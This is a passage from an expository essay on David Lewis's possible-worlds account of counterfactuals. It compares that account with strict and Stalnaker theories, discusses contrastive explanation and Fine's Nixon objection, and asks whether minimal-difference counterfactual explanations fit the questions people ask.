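# Lewis's account of counterfactuals and whether it fits explanations given to people

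## Counterfactuals, possible worlds and explanations

A counterfactual is a conditional sentence about what would have been true if something had been different, such as "If I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train." The "if" part is the antecedent and the "would" part is the consequent. People use counterfactuals to assign blame and learn from mistakes, and philosophers have used them to analyze causation, knowledge and free choice. The best-known account of what makes a counterfactual true comes from the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001), in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973). Roughly, "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true on this account when C holds in the situations where A holds that are otherwise most like the actual one.

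Counterfactuals also serve as explanations. A bank that refuses a loan can tell the applicant, "If your income had been 5,000 higher, we would have granted it." Researchers who try to explain software decisions have adopted this form. They also took from Lewis the idea that a good explanation names the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. To judge whether Lewis's account supports that idea, we need to distinguish what makes a counterfactual true from what makes it a good answer to somebody's question.

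### Counterfactuals and indicative conditionals

Plenty of "if" sentences are not counterfactuals. The standard illustration is a pair of sentences that Khoo (2015), in *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, credits to the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

"If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional, and anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy ought to accept it. The speaker treats Kennedy's death as a known fact and doubts only who fired. "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and it makes the much stronger claim that the killing would have gone ahead without Oswald, perhaps because a second gunman stood ready. If Oswald acted alone, it is false. The two sentences share nearly all their words, yet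 the first can be true while the second is false, so the difference must lie in what the speaker holds fixed while making the supposition.

A rough grammatical test for a counterfactual is whether it still sounds fine after the speaker has denied its antecedent. "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" sounds fine, but "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds wrong.

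The name "counterfactual" is a little misleading, because the antecedent can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Jones, who is ill. Someone could argue that he swallowed arsenic by saying that if he had, his symptoms would have been just the ones he has. A false antecedent is therefore typical of counterfactuals but not part of their definition, so some writers prefer the term "subjunctive conditional". Khoo complains that it is often unclear what the division of conditionals into two classes amounts to. Explanations are concerned with the typical case, where the antecedent is false, as when a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to know what would have happened otherwise.

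The truth of a counterfactual depends on more than whether its antecedent and consequent are true. The material conditional of elementary logic depends only on their truth, and it is false only when the antecedent is true and the consequent false. Suppose nobody heated a piece of butter. Read as a material conditional, "If I had heated this butter to 150°F, it would have melted" counts as true because its antecedent is false. "If I had heated this butter to 150°F, it would not have melted" counts as true for the same reason, although only the first should.

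### Goodman's problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had used the butter to make that point, went on in 1947 to ask what that something could be. Take a match that nobody has struck. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems plainly true. But a struck match lights only if it is dry, the room contains oxygen, the air is fairly still, the friction produces enough heat, and the laws of physics and chemistry hold as usual. The speaker mentions none of these conditions. Anyone who accepts the sentence imagines the match being struck while keeping many other facts as they actually are, and Goodman's problem is to say which facts to keep.

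When we ask what would have happened if I had struck this match, we cannot keep all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match never lit. A more careful rule would drop only the facts that contradict the antecedent. That removes the fact that nobody struck the match but leaves the fact that it stayed unlit, since a person can strike a match without lighting it. If we keep the oxygen, the dryness, the friction and the laws, it follows that the match lights. But if we keep the dryness, the friction, the laws and the unlit match, it follows just as strictly that there was no oxygen. This would support the absurd sentence "If I had struck this match, there would have been no oxygen in the room." Both sets of facts are consistent with the striking, so logic gives no reason to prefer the first.

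Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the antecedent. As he saw, it is circular to define these as the facts that would still have held if the antecedent had been true. The definition sorts the facts correctly, since the oxygen would still have been there if I had struck the match, and the match would not have stayed unlit. But these are two more counterfactuals with the same antecedent, and each needs its own stock of background facts.

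### Possible worlds

We can also state Goodman's question in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, down to the position of each grain of dust. The actual world is one of them. An A-world is a world in which A is true. Supposing that I struck the match means considering the worlds in which I strike it, and the question is then which of those worlds matter.

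The worlds in which I strike the match vary widely. In some the room has no air, and in others the match is soaked or a wizard has cast a spell on it. If the match had to light in all of them, the ordinary sentence about striking it would be false, and so would nearly every counterfactual that people accept. William Todd stated a better idea in 1964, that the imagined world should be "as much like the actual one as possible", and around 1970 Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and several others independently worked it out. Worlds are ordered by closeness, which is how similar they are to the world from which one is judging. A world in which I strike the match and little else is different is closer than those with the airless room or the wizard, and in that world the match lights. Lewis's formal truth conditions make this precise.

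Possible worlds do not by themselves solve Goodman's problem. The facts to keep are now those that our world shares with the closest worlds where the antecedent is true, and we still need to explain what makes one world more similar to ours than another. But people seem able to judge similarity without first settling any counterfactuals, as when they compare two cities or two faces. If they can do the same for whole worlds, the account escapes Goodman's circle.

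Lewis also believed that other possible worlds exist as concretely as our own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* presents this doctrine as concrete modal realism. However, a reader who treats possible worlds as only a bookkeeping device can use his account of counterfactuals unchanged.

### Asking why this rather than that

Counterfactuals bear on explanation mainly through causes. Suppose that Suzy throws a rock at a window while Billy ties his shoes, and the window shatters. Suzy's throw caused the damage and Billy's shoe-tying did not. A natural explanation of this difference is that the window would have survived if Suzy had not thrown the rock, but would still have shattered if Billy had not tied his shoes. Philosophers now agree that this simple test for causes needs repair, but hardly anyone doubts that causation and counterfactual dependence are closely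 related.

The test counts far too many things as causes for someone who wants to explain an event. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis lists an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car among the causes of a car crash. The causes of those causes are also part of the crash's history. They include the building of the road and even the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother, an event that nobody asking why the crash happened wants to hear about.

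"Why P?" is usually short for "Why P rather than Q?", and this contrast narrows down which causes are relevant. Q is the outcome or category that the person asking has in mind as the alternative, and philosophers often call it the foil or the contrast class. The philosopher of science Lipton gives an example in *Making a Difference*. A car is belching thick black smoke, and its owner asks why. A complete list of the causes would be nearly useless, because many of them are also causes of the car's running at all, and removing one of those might stop the smoke by stopping the engine. The owner wants to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally, so the helpful answer names a fault that a normally running car does not have and that can be repaired to make this one run normally.

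The same event can have different correct explanations, depending on the contrast class. A farmer in India may blame a famine there on the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government's failure to store food. They need not disagree, because the drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the failure to store food explains why the famine is in India rather than in other countries that the drought also hit.

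Lipton draws from such cases a general account: to explain why P rather than Q, cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. This resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the reasoning behind controlled experiments, which compares a case that shows an effect with a similar case that does not and looks for what differs between them. Suppose that Smith develops paresis, a disease that follows untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it no longer explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. Lipton admits that the account is too simple. Real cases seldom differ in only one respect, and a full theory would have to say what to cite when there are several differences, some of which may have opposing effects.

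Contrasts also help with a version of Goodman's problem. Asking what made the difference between a famine and no famine is partly asking how earlier events would have differed if the famine had not occurred. This has no definite answer, since the rains might have come or the government might have filled its stores. Lewis normally resists running counterfactuals backwards in time, and Lipton thinks he is wrong to resist. If the question compares India with other countries in drought, the listener knows to hold the drought fixed and look for another difference. If it compares this year with earlier years, the listener knows to hold the empty stores fixed. In effect, the person asking settles some of the background facts without having to list them.

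Often nobody states the contrast class, and the listener has to guess it. Supposedly, a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The joke works because Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the reporter wanted to know why he robbed anything.

Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), tested how people guess which contrast an asker has in mind. About 200 participants read 15 short scenarios, variations on five basic ones. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. One group chose what the asker meant: why Sally rather than Frank, why open the window rather than leave it shut, or why the window rather than the air conditioning. A second group, before learning what Sally did, picked what could happen next. A third picked the alternative closest to what had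 happened, and a fourth picked what could have happened instead. The first group's answers correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with judgments of the closest alternative (0.62) and of what could happen next (0.58). So similarity to the actual event was some guide to the contrast class, but people's sense of what could have happened instead was a better one. Participants chose among three given answers, and the measures overlapped heavily, so the experiment ranks the three guides but doesn't show how people come up with a contrast class on their own.

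Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research on explanation drew lessons from the social sciences for designers of AI systems. Besch and Gerstenberg note that Miller called the contrastive character of explanations perhaps the most important of these lessons.

### Truth and explanatory value

Whether a counterfactual is true is a different question from which true counterfactual explains an outcome to the person who asked about it. The two are easy to confuse because both involve imagining a case that departs from the actual one. Someone asking whether a counterfactual is true already has its antecedent, as in "If I had struck the match, would it have lit?" Someone who wants an explanation has an outcome and a contrast class, and still needs the antecedent. Many antecedents would turn the outcome into its alternative, and each yields a true counterfactual, so choosing among them requires a criterion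 other than truth.

When an airliner crashes on landing, investigators will cite a broken component, a pilot's error or a sudden shift in the wind, but not gravity, as Cheng and Novick (1991) point out. The investigators would accept that "If there had been no gravity, the plane would not have crashed" is true. But it does not explain the crash, because they want to know why this flight crashed rather than landing safely, and gravity also acts on flights that land safely. Hilton (1991) makes the same point about the atomic bombing of Japan. The war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition of the bombing, but it "has no explanatory value" if the two countries were also at war in the comparison case.

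Gravity can be a good explanation for some questions, such as why a plane with dead engines comes down when a spacecraft with dead engines, far from any planet, keeps coasting. The counterfactual about gravity is true whichever question is asked, even when it is not a useful answer. Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, also accepted that a causal claim can be true without being useful. He wrote that calling the availability of petrol a cause of the car crash would be "strange, though I think not false".

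A counterfactual can also satisfy the listener and still be false. Lewis imagines a person who expects every good explanation of current events to uncover the secret work of the CIA. Suppose a foreign leader drops dead, and this person hears, "If the CIA had left him alone, he would still be alive." The sentence fits the contrast the person has in mind and fully satisfies their curiosity. But if the leader died of a bad heart and no agent came near him, it is false, and Lewis gives it no credit for being what the person hoped to hear.

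## Lewis's truth conditions and what "minimal difference" means in them

Lewis opens *Counterfactuals* with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." He takes it to mean roughly that kangaroos topple over in any possible state of affairs in which they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as the lack of tails permits. Taking the tails off all kangaroos is a large change, but that does not count against the sentence, because the "if" part already specifies it. Only the other differences have to be as small as possible.

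An imagined world cannot differ from ours only in the antecedent. Lewis writes in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that differences between worlds "never come singly, but in infinite multitudes". For example, a world could not differ from ours only in that Caesar never led his army over the Rubicon, the river whose crossing began a civil war. If his ambitions, his character and the laws of psychology were all as they actually are, it is hard to see why he would have stayed on his own side. And if he did stay, his orders to the camp would have been different and no oars would have splashed in the water. The most we can ask is that the imagined world have no differences from ours beyond those the antecedent brings with it.

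### The exact condition

To turn this into a definition, Lewis needs an ordering of worlds by closeness. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) takes overall similarity between worlds as basic and does not say how to weigh one respect of similarity against another, a question he took up in later work. He puts only two formal requirements on the ordering. First, for any two worlds, either one is closer than the other or they tie. Second, the world from which we judge must be closer to itself than any other world is, which philosophers call centring.

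Lewis writes A □→ C for "If A had been so, C would have been so." This counterfactual is true at a world w if and only if one of two conditions holds:

- there is no possible A-world, or
- some world in which A and C both hold is closer to w than every world in which A holds and C does not.

Under the second condition, the counterfactual is true if making A true together with C requires a smaller departure from w than making A true without C.

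The first condition covers counterfactuals whose "if" part is impossible. Geometry allows only five regular solids, such as the cube, so no possible world has a sixth. "If there were a sixth regular solid, the war would be over" is therefore true on Lewis's account, and so is "If there were a sixth regular solid, the war would not be over." Philosophers call such counterfactuals vacuously true. Lewis was content with this result because he doubted that people would confidently deny such sentences. He thought they were odd because the "if" part is irrelevant to the "would" part, and that relevance belongs to the theory of conversation, not the theory of truth.

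The ordering can also be pictured as a set of nested spheres around w. A sphere is a set of worlds that are all closer to w than any world outside the set. Of any two spheres, one contains the other, because if each contained a world that the other lacked, each of these worlds would have to be closer to w than the other, which is impossible. A counterfactual with a possible antecedent is true when some sphere contains at least one A-world and C holds in every A-world within that sphere. Lewis liked this version because it does not assume that similarity can be measured with numbers, since the spheres show which of two worlds is closer but not by how much.

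### A model with five worlds

Lewis illustrates his account with a sequence of sentences about people who shirk their duty. We can give them a setting. Ann and Ben are lifeguards on the same beach. A swimmer gets into trouble, both lifeguards are at their posts, and they bring the swimmer back alive. Suppose that only four other worlds are worth considering, and that they stand in this order around the actual one:

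| World | Ann | Ben | What happens | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | stays | stays | the swimmer lives | centre |
| Cover | leaves | stays | Ben saves the swimmer | first ring |
| Empty | leaves | leaves | the swimmer drowns | second ring |
| Cramp | leaves | stays | Ben gets a cramp and the swimmer drowns | second ring |
| Stranger | leaves | leaves | a passer-by risks his life and saves the swimmer | third ring |

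The counterfactual "If Ann had left, the swimmer would have lived" is true. Ann leaves in four of the worlds, and the swimmer drowns in two of them, Empty and Cramp, but the closest of the four is Cover, where the swimmer lives. The result is the same using spheres, because the sphere made up of Actual and Cover contains one world in which Ann leaves, and the swimmer lives in that world.

"If Ann and Ben had both left, the swimmer would have drowned" is also true. Both lifeguards leave only in Empty and Stranger, and the swimmer drowns in Empty, the closer of the two. "If Ann and Ben had both left and a passer-by had swum out at the risk of his life, the swimmer would have lived" is true because the swimmer lives in Stranger, the only world that fits the antecedent.

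The three sentences form a Sobel sequence, named after Howard Sobel. Each antecedent adds a condition to the one before, and each addition reverses the outcome. So the inference from "If A, would C" to "If A and B, would C", known as strengthening the antecedent, is invalid on Lewis's account. Adding "and Ben had left" rules out Cover, so the closest world that fits is further away, and the swimmer's fate may be different there.

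The ordering depends on which world is at the centre. People in Empty, where the swimmer drowned, might say, "If Ben had stayed, the swimmer would have lived." To judge this, we rank worlds by similarity to Empty. Cover is then presumably closer than Actual, because Ann is missing from her post in both Empty and Cover.

Under centring, if A holds in the actual world, then the actual world is the closest A-world, and the counterfactual is true just when C actually holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives a supporting example. A friend says, "If you were to bet on heads, you would win." You place the bet, the coin lands heads, and your friend says, "See, I was right!" That seems fair. Yet if you learn that somebody flipped a fair coin and it landed heads, it sounds strange to conclude, "If somebody had flipped the coin, it would have landed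 heads." Lewis thought that a counterfactual with a true antecedent is usually inappropriate to say, but that this doesn't affect whether it is true. He admitted that the case for calling such a counterfactual true when its consequent is true was the less compelling part of his view. Anyone who rejects that part can let other worlds tie with the actual world for closeness.

### Hoover, and Boris and Olga

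Two other familiar patterns of inference fail for the same reason. One is transitivity, the step from "If A, would B" and "If B, would C" to "If A, would C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a counterexample from Stalnaker about J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely anti-communist director of the FBI. Suppose that Hoover would have been a patriot wherever he was born, and that an American communist of his day counted as a traitor. Then these two counterfactuals seem true:

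- If Hoover had been a communist, he would have been a traitor.
- If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist.

But it does not follow that if Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor, because as a Russian patriot he would have been loyal to Russia. On Lewis's account, the inference fails because the closest worlds in which Hoover is a communist are ones in which he is still an American, and so a traitor. The worlds in which he is born a Russian and is a communist are further away. One premise therefore concerns an American communist and the other a Russian one.

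A restricted form of transitivity is still valid, in which we infer "If A, would C" from "If A, would B" and "If A and B, would C". If B holds in all the closest A-worlds, those are also the closest worlds in which A and B both hold, so C holds in them. For Hoover, the second premise would be "If Hoover had been born a Russian and been a communist, he would have been a traitor." This is plainly false, so the restricted rule does not let us conclude that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian.

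Contraposition is the step from "If A, would C" to "If not C, would not A". In Lewis's counterexample, Olga went to a party and Boris did not. Boris wanted to go but stayed at home to avoid Olga, who was eager to see him. Each could easily find out where the other would be. "If Boris had gone, Olga would have gone" is true, since his presence would only have given her another reason to go. But "If Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone" is false, because her absence would have removed his only reason for staying away.

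The closest world in which Boris goes is one where both go. The closest world in which Olga stays away is one where Boris goes without her. This second judgment shows that closeness is not a count of changed facts. If we count only who went to the party, the world where nobody goes differs from the actual world in one fact, Olga's absence, while the world where Boris goes alone differs in two. But in the world where nobody goes, Boris misses a party he wanted to attend although nothing keeps him away. Closeness here depends more on preserving his wishes and how he acts on them than on preserving his absence.

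### The rival view: strict conditionals

An older theory holds that counterfactuals are strict conditionals. Charles Sanders Peirce first stated it in 1896, and C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis) later developed it. On this view, "If A, would C" is true when C holds in every accessible A-world, that is, every A-world that counts as possible for present purposes. Strengthening the antecedent is then valid, because every world in which A and B both hold is an A-world. Transitivity and contraposition are valid too.

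Lewis took Sobel sequences to refute this theory, as the lifeguard example illustrates. "If Ann had left, the swimmer would have lived" is a true strict conditional only if Empty and Cramp are not accessible. That leaves Stranger as the only world in which both lifeguards leave. If Stranger is accessible, "If Ann and Ben had both left, the swimmer would have drowned" is false when it should be true. If Stranger is not accessible, no accessible world fits the antecedent, so the sentence is vacuously true, but so is "If Ann and Ben had both left, the swimmer would have lived," which should be false. No single set of accessible worlds therefore gives the correct verdict on all these sentences.

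Lewis concluded that counterfactuals are "variably strict", which means that the worlds we have to consider depend on the antecedent. We should ignore worlds with a different law of gravity when we ask what would have happened if someone had let go of his pen, but we have to consider them when we ask what would happen if the planets moved in spirals.

Modern defenders of the strict theory, such as Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, reply that the set of accessible worlds changes during a conversation. When a speaker begins with "If Ann had left, the swimmer would have lived," the listeners are considering only Actual and Cover, and the sentence is true. The speaker then says, "If Ann and Ben had both left, the swimmer would have drowned." A counterfactual presupposes that some accessible world fits its antecedent. None does yet, so the listeners add Empty, and the new sentence is true of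 the larger set. On this view, strengthening the antecedent never fails in a fixed context, and only seems to fail here because the context changed between the two sentences. Similarly, "It is raining" follows from "It is raining" even though the rain may stop before the speaker has finished repeating it.

The strict theory can also explain why Sobel sequences sound much worse in reverse, which Irene Heim noticed and which is awkward for Lewis. It is fine to say, "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race; but if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would not have won," but not to begin with the broken leg and then add, "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race." On Lewis's account, both sentences are true in either order. On the strict theory, mentioning the broken leg brings worlds where the speaker has one into consideration. Those worlds are still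 under consideration when the speaker reaches the simpler sentence, so that sentence is false.

Grammar also seems to support strengthening, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. We can say "I doubt she ever saw any movies" but not "I believe she ever saw any movies". Many linguists think that "ever" and "any" need a setting in which a general claim implies more specific ones. Doubting that she is at the movies implies doubting that she is there eating popcorn, but believing the first does not imply believing the second. Since "If she had ever seen any movies, she would have eaten popcorn" is good English, the antecedent of a counterfactual looks like such a setting, which would make strengthening valid. However, "ever" and "any" also appear in questions and after superlatives, where the linguists' condition does not hold.

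Sennet and Fisher (2026) argue that neither the reversed sequences nor these words favor von Fintel's theory, and they offer counterexamples to his treatment of both. They defend Lewis's approach using pragmatics, the study of what makes a sentence appropriate to say, as opposed to true. On this kind of account, a speaker who has just brought up the broken leg, and cannot rule it out, should not flatly say that an Olympic athlete would have won, even though the sentence may be true.

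The strict theory also needs some ordering of worlds by similarity. When the listeners enlarge the set to include a world where both lifeguards leave, they must add Empty and not Stranger. If they added both, "If Ann and Ben had both left, the swimmer would have drowned" would be false. Some strict theorists therefore propose adding only the most similar worlds that fit the antecedent. These theorists disagree with Lewis about whether similarity belongs to the meaning of a counterfactual or to the rules for how context changes during a conversation.

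### Stalnaker's one closest world

"The closest world", in the singular, belongs to Stalnaker's theory. Stalnaker (1968) tells us to consider a possible world in which the antecedent is true and "which otherwise differs minimally from the actual world". The conditional is true if the consequent is true in that world. Formally, he uses a selection function, which takes an antecedent and a starting world and returns one world where the antecedent holds. Lewis's description of a world that differs from ours only as much as the antecedent requires leads up to this proposal, which he credits to Stalnaker and then revises twice.

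Stalnaker arrived at his formula from a test for conditionals that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The test is to add the antecedent to one's beliefs, adjust the others just enough to keep them consistent, and see whether the consequent follows. Stalnaker thought of a possible world as the counterpart in reality of such a stock of beliefs. Dohrn (2020), in *Counterfactual Conditionals*, doubts that the test leads to the formula. A reasonable person may not change as few beliefs as possible, since the right response to a new supposition may be to give up whatever it counts against. The world that differs minimally from ours also shares countless facts with ours that nobody knows, which cannot have been among anyone's beliefs. So the formula needs support from its verdicts on particular counterfactuals.

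Lewis's first revision concerns ties for the closest world. The composer Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and a world close to ours corresponds to each possibility. Some fact about their lives might make one of these worlds closer, but Lewis found it implausible that ties could never occur among infinitely many worlds. If these two worlds tie, there is no single closest world. A rule that requires the consequent to hold at the closest world "if there is one" then makes any consequent true, including that Bizet and Verdi would have been Ukrainian.

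Lewis therefore looks at all the closest worlds. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been either both French or both Italian, since this holds in each of the tied worlds. But it is false that they would have been French, and false that they would have been Italian. Lewis can also say that they might have been French and might have been Italian, because he defines "If A, might C" as true exactly when "If A, would not C" is false.

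Stalnaker cannot use this definition, because his theory allows only one closest world, and the definition would then make "might" equivalent to "would." He proposes instead that "might" expresses uncertainty about the whole conditional. "If John had been invited, he might have come" then means that, for all the speaker knows, John would have come if invited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* raises a problem for both philosophers with sentences like "If John had come, he would have had a drink and might have liked it." Because "would" and "might" share one antecedent here, the sentence fits neither Stalnaker's view, on which "might" applies to the whole conditional, nor Lewis's, on which "might" has its own kind of conditional.

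Stalnaker treats ties as a kind of vagueness. "Similar" can be made precise in more than one way. Some ways make the world with two Frenchmen closest, and others make the world with two Italians closest. "They would have been French" is then neither true nor false, but "Either they would have been French or they would have been Italian" is true however we make "similar" precise. Lewis agreed that this deals with ties about as well as his own account does, and his remaining objection was about "might".

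There is evidence for Stalnaker's view. If somebody tells you, "It is not the case that if you ate that mushroom, you would live," you will take this to mean that if you ate it, you would die. That inference is valid if there is one closest world, but not if the closest worlds include some in which you live and some in which you die.

An even better argument uses a fair coin that nobody ever flips. Most people think that if somebody had flipped it, it would have been 50 percent likely to land heads and 50 percent likely to land tails. The counterfactuals "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is the sum, 100 percent, as Stalnaker's theory implies. On Lewis's account, if the heads-worlds and the tails-worlds tie, both counterfactuals are false, and it is hard to see why people would give them any probability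 above zero. The strict theory has the same trouble, because flipping a coin guarantees neither result.

So the case for a single closest world is serious, even though the Bizet and Verdi example makes choosing one look arbitrary. But it is a case against Lewis. Anyone who accepts it and says that a counterfactual is about the one world with minimal differences should credit the theory to Stalnaker.

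### When there is no closest world

Lewis's second revision concerns the limit assumption, the claim that for any possible antecedent some antecedent-worlds are closest. Even a rule that allows ties needs this assumption, since it refers to what happens in all the closest worlds. Lewis's counterexample is the antecedent "If I were over seven feet tall". For any world in which he is over seven feet tall, there is another in which he is over by less, such as half an inch instead of an inch. If worlds are closer to ours when his height in them is nearer his actual height, no antecedent-world is closest.

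A rule about all the closest worlds then goes wrong in the same way as before, because there are no such worlds and so anything holds in all of them. Lewis points out that, under this rule, it would even be true that he would bump his head on the sky if he were that tall.

This is why Lewis defines the truth of a counterfactual by comparing worlds, without referring to a closest one. The sentence about the sky is false because no world in which Lewis is over seven feet tall and bumps his head on the sky is closer than every world in which he is over seven feet tall and does not. "If I were over seven feet tall, I would be under seven feet one inch" is true because a world in which he is seven feet and half an inch tall is closer than any world in which he is seven feet one inch or taller.

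Lewis did not think every antecedent about height works like this. Perhaps a change in a single gene would have made him seven feet one inch tall, while any height between seven feet and that would have needed changes in many genes. Then a world where he is seven feet one inch tall could be closer than one where he is seven feet and half an inch tall, although his height there is further from his actual height.

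John Pollock and Hans Herzberger pointed out a cost of giving up the limit assumption. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, where he also attacks the appeal to "most similar" worlds more widely, puts the difficulty in the form of an argument that ends in a contradiction. It begins with a rule that both Lewis and Stalnaker accept. If it is true that "If A, would B" and also that "If A, would C", then it is true that "If A, would B and C". The argument applies this rule to infinitely many consequents at once:

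1. If I were over seven feet tall, I would be less than one inch over. By the same reasoning, I would be less than half an inch over, less than a third of an inch over, and in general less than 1/n of an inch over, for every whole number n. Each of these counterfactuals is true on Lewis's ordering.
2. Combine all of them. If I were over seven feet tall, I would be over by less than 1/n of an inch for every n.
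3. Anyone over seven feet tall is over by some definite amount. So if I were over seven feet tall, I would be over by ε inches, for some number ε greater than zero.
4. Combine the last two steps. If I were over seven feet tall, I would be over by an amount that is greater than zero and yet smaller than every fraction 1/n.
5. No real number is like that. If ε is one fiftieth, for example, it is not smaller than one fifty-first. So if I were over seven feet tall, a contradiction would be true.
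6. No possible world makes a contradiction true, so the counterfactual in step 5 could only be true vacuously. It would have to be impossible for me to be over seven feet tall, which it plainly is not.

Lewis can avoid the contradiction by rejecting step 2, because on his definition the rule holds for any finite number of consequents but not for infinitely many. Each counterfactual in step 1 is true because of some world that is close enough, but the later ones require closer and closer worlds, and no single world is close enough for all of them. But he then has to accept every counterfactual in an infinite list while denying that their consequents would all have been true together, which most people would find hard to believe.

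Hájek has another objection that needs no infinite list. If the antecedent is changed from "over seven feet tall" to "at least seven feet tall", the same ordering has a closest height, so "If I were at least seven feet tall, I would be exactly seven feet tall" is true. My height would be seven feet to infinitely many decimal places, although the antecedent allows countless other heights. Lewis had complained that Stalnaker's theory arbitrarily picks one nationality for Bizet and Verdi, and here his own ordering picks one height. The objection is to ranking these worlds by height alone, which Lewis needed for his counterexample, so it weakens his case against the limit assumption but not his definition.

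Stalnaker replies that tiny differences usually do not count. In most conversations, nobody cares whether a man is a thousandth of an inch taller, so worlds that differ only by that much are equally close, and there are closest worlds after all. If every difference did matter in some context, he thinks it would be wrong to use an antecedent like "over seven feet tall" there, just as it would be wrong to talk about the shortest line longer than an inch.

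Lewis also considered keeping the limit assumption by adding impossible worlds to the ordering. In one such world, he would be over seven feet tall, but not 7.1 feet or more, not 7.01 feet or more, not 7.001 feet or more, and so on forever. Any finite number of these claims can be true together in a possible world, but not all of them. He thought it would be very bad to believe in such worlds, though he saw no harm in treating them as mere sets of sentences. Adding them doesn't change the truth value of any counterfactual at a possible world.

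The limit assumption makes no difference for most everyday counterfactuals. Lewis notes that whenever there are closest A-worlds, his definition reduces to a simpler one, on which "If A, would C" is true when C holds in all of them.

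## Which similarities between worlds count

To apply Lewis's definition, we must first know which worlds are closer to ours than others. His two formal requirements help very little, because countless orderings meet them. For example, an ordering that put the actual world first and worlds with wizards next would meet both, but it would give absurd results for ordinary counterfactuals.

In 1973 Lewis proposed that closeness between worlds is similarity in the everyday sense. We judge counterfactuals, he wrote, by applying our "familiar, intuitive concept of comparative overall similarity" to whole worlds (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Judgments of overall similarity are vague. New York and San Francisco, for example, are alike in politics and cost of living but unlike in terrain and climate, so whether they count as similar cities depends on how much each of these matters.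 Lewis accepted this vagueness because he thought that counterfactuals were vague too, and that an account of them should be vague in the same way.

W. V. Quine's example of Julius Caesar in the Korean War supports Lewis. Someone talking about Caesar's brutality might say, "If Caesar had been in command in Korea ..." Someone talking about his choice of weapons might say he would have used catapults. Each remark can be right in its own conversation, though nobody can sensibly make both at once. Lewis explains this by supposing that listeners try to order worlds so that the speaker has a chance of being right. When they hear about the atom bomb, they give more weight to what commanders in Korea knew about weapons, so in the closest worlds Caesar knows about modern ones. When they hear about catapults, they give more weight to what the historical Caesar knew.

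Context can also decide whether we keep the past as it was. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, discusses Jim and Jack, who quarreled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ever ask for help after a quarrel, so one can argue that if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument and thinks people who accept it are right as long as they keep to the ordering it requires. They soon return to a standard ordering, on which the quarrel still happened and Jim has somehow overcome his pride. Lewis's later proposal is about this standard ordering.

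### Fine's objection

In a 1975 review of Lewis's book, the philosopher Kit Fine argued that everyday similarity gives the wrong answer to a simple counterfactual. Suppose that President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack, that he never pressed it, and that there never is a nuclear war. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. On Lewis's definition, this requires some world where Nixon presses the button and war follows to be closer to ours than every world where he presses it and no war follows. But in one world without a war, he presses the button, the signal fails in the wire, and life goes on much as it actually did. By everyday standards, that world is far more like ours than any world with a nuclear war. So if closeness is everyday similarity, the counterfactual is false.

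Jonathan Bennett, in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, notes that the trouble with the nuclear war example also affects other conditionals whose consequents would make a big difference to the world. Whenever a small event would have had large effects, we can imagine an accident that cancels them, and the world with the accident will be more similar to ours by everyday standards.

Lewis could not answer the objection by saying that similarity is vague. Because it is vague, people can disagree about New York and San Francisco, but no ordinary understanding of "similar" makes a devastated planet more like ours than an intact one with a faulty wire. The objection therefore defeats the 1973 answer but not the definition, which would still give the right result with a different ordering of worlds, and Lewis set out to find one.

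He already had an argument, which he owed to Pavel Tichý and Richard Hall, that closeness must differ from everyday similarity. Both of these sentences seem true:

- If Nixon had pressed the button, the world would be very different.
- If Nixon had pressed the button and the signal had died in the wire, the world would not be very different.

We must be using one kind of similarity to pick out the relevant worlds and another to describe them. If closeness were the same as the similarity we have in mind when we call a world "very different", then a world where Nixon presses the button but the signal dies in the wire would be closer to ours than any very different world where he presses it. The first sentence would then be false, but both sentences are true.

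Lewis therefore worked backwards from counterfactuals that seem clearly true to an ordering of worlds that would make them true. Such an ordering may completely ignore some similarities and differences, as everyday judgments do. Someone comparing Wittgenstein's writings with Heidegger's, for example, gives no weight to the ratio of vowels to consonants.

### Four worlds in which Nixon presses the button

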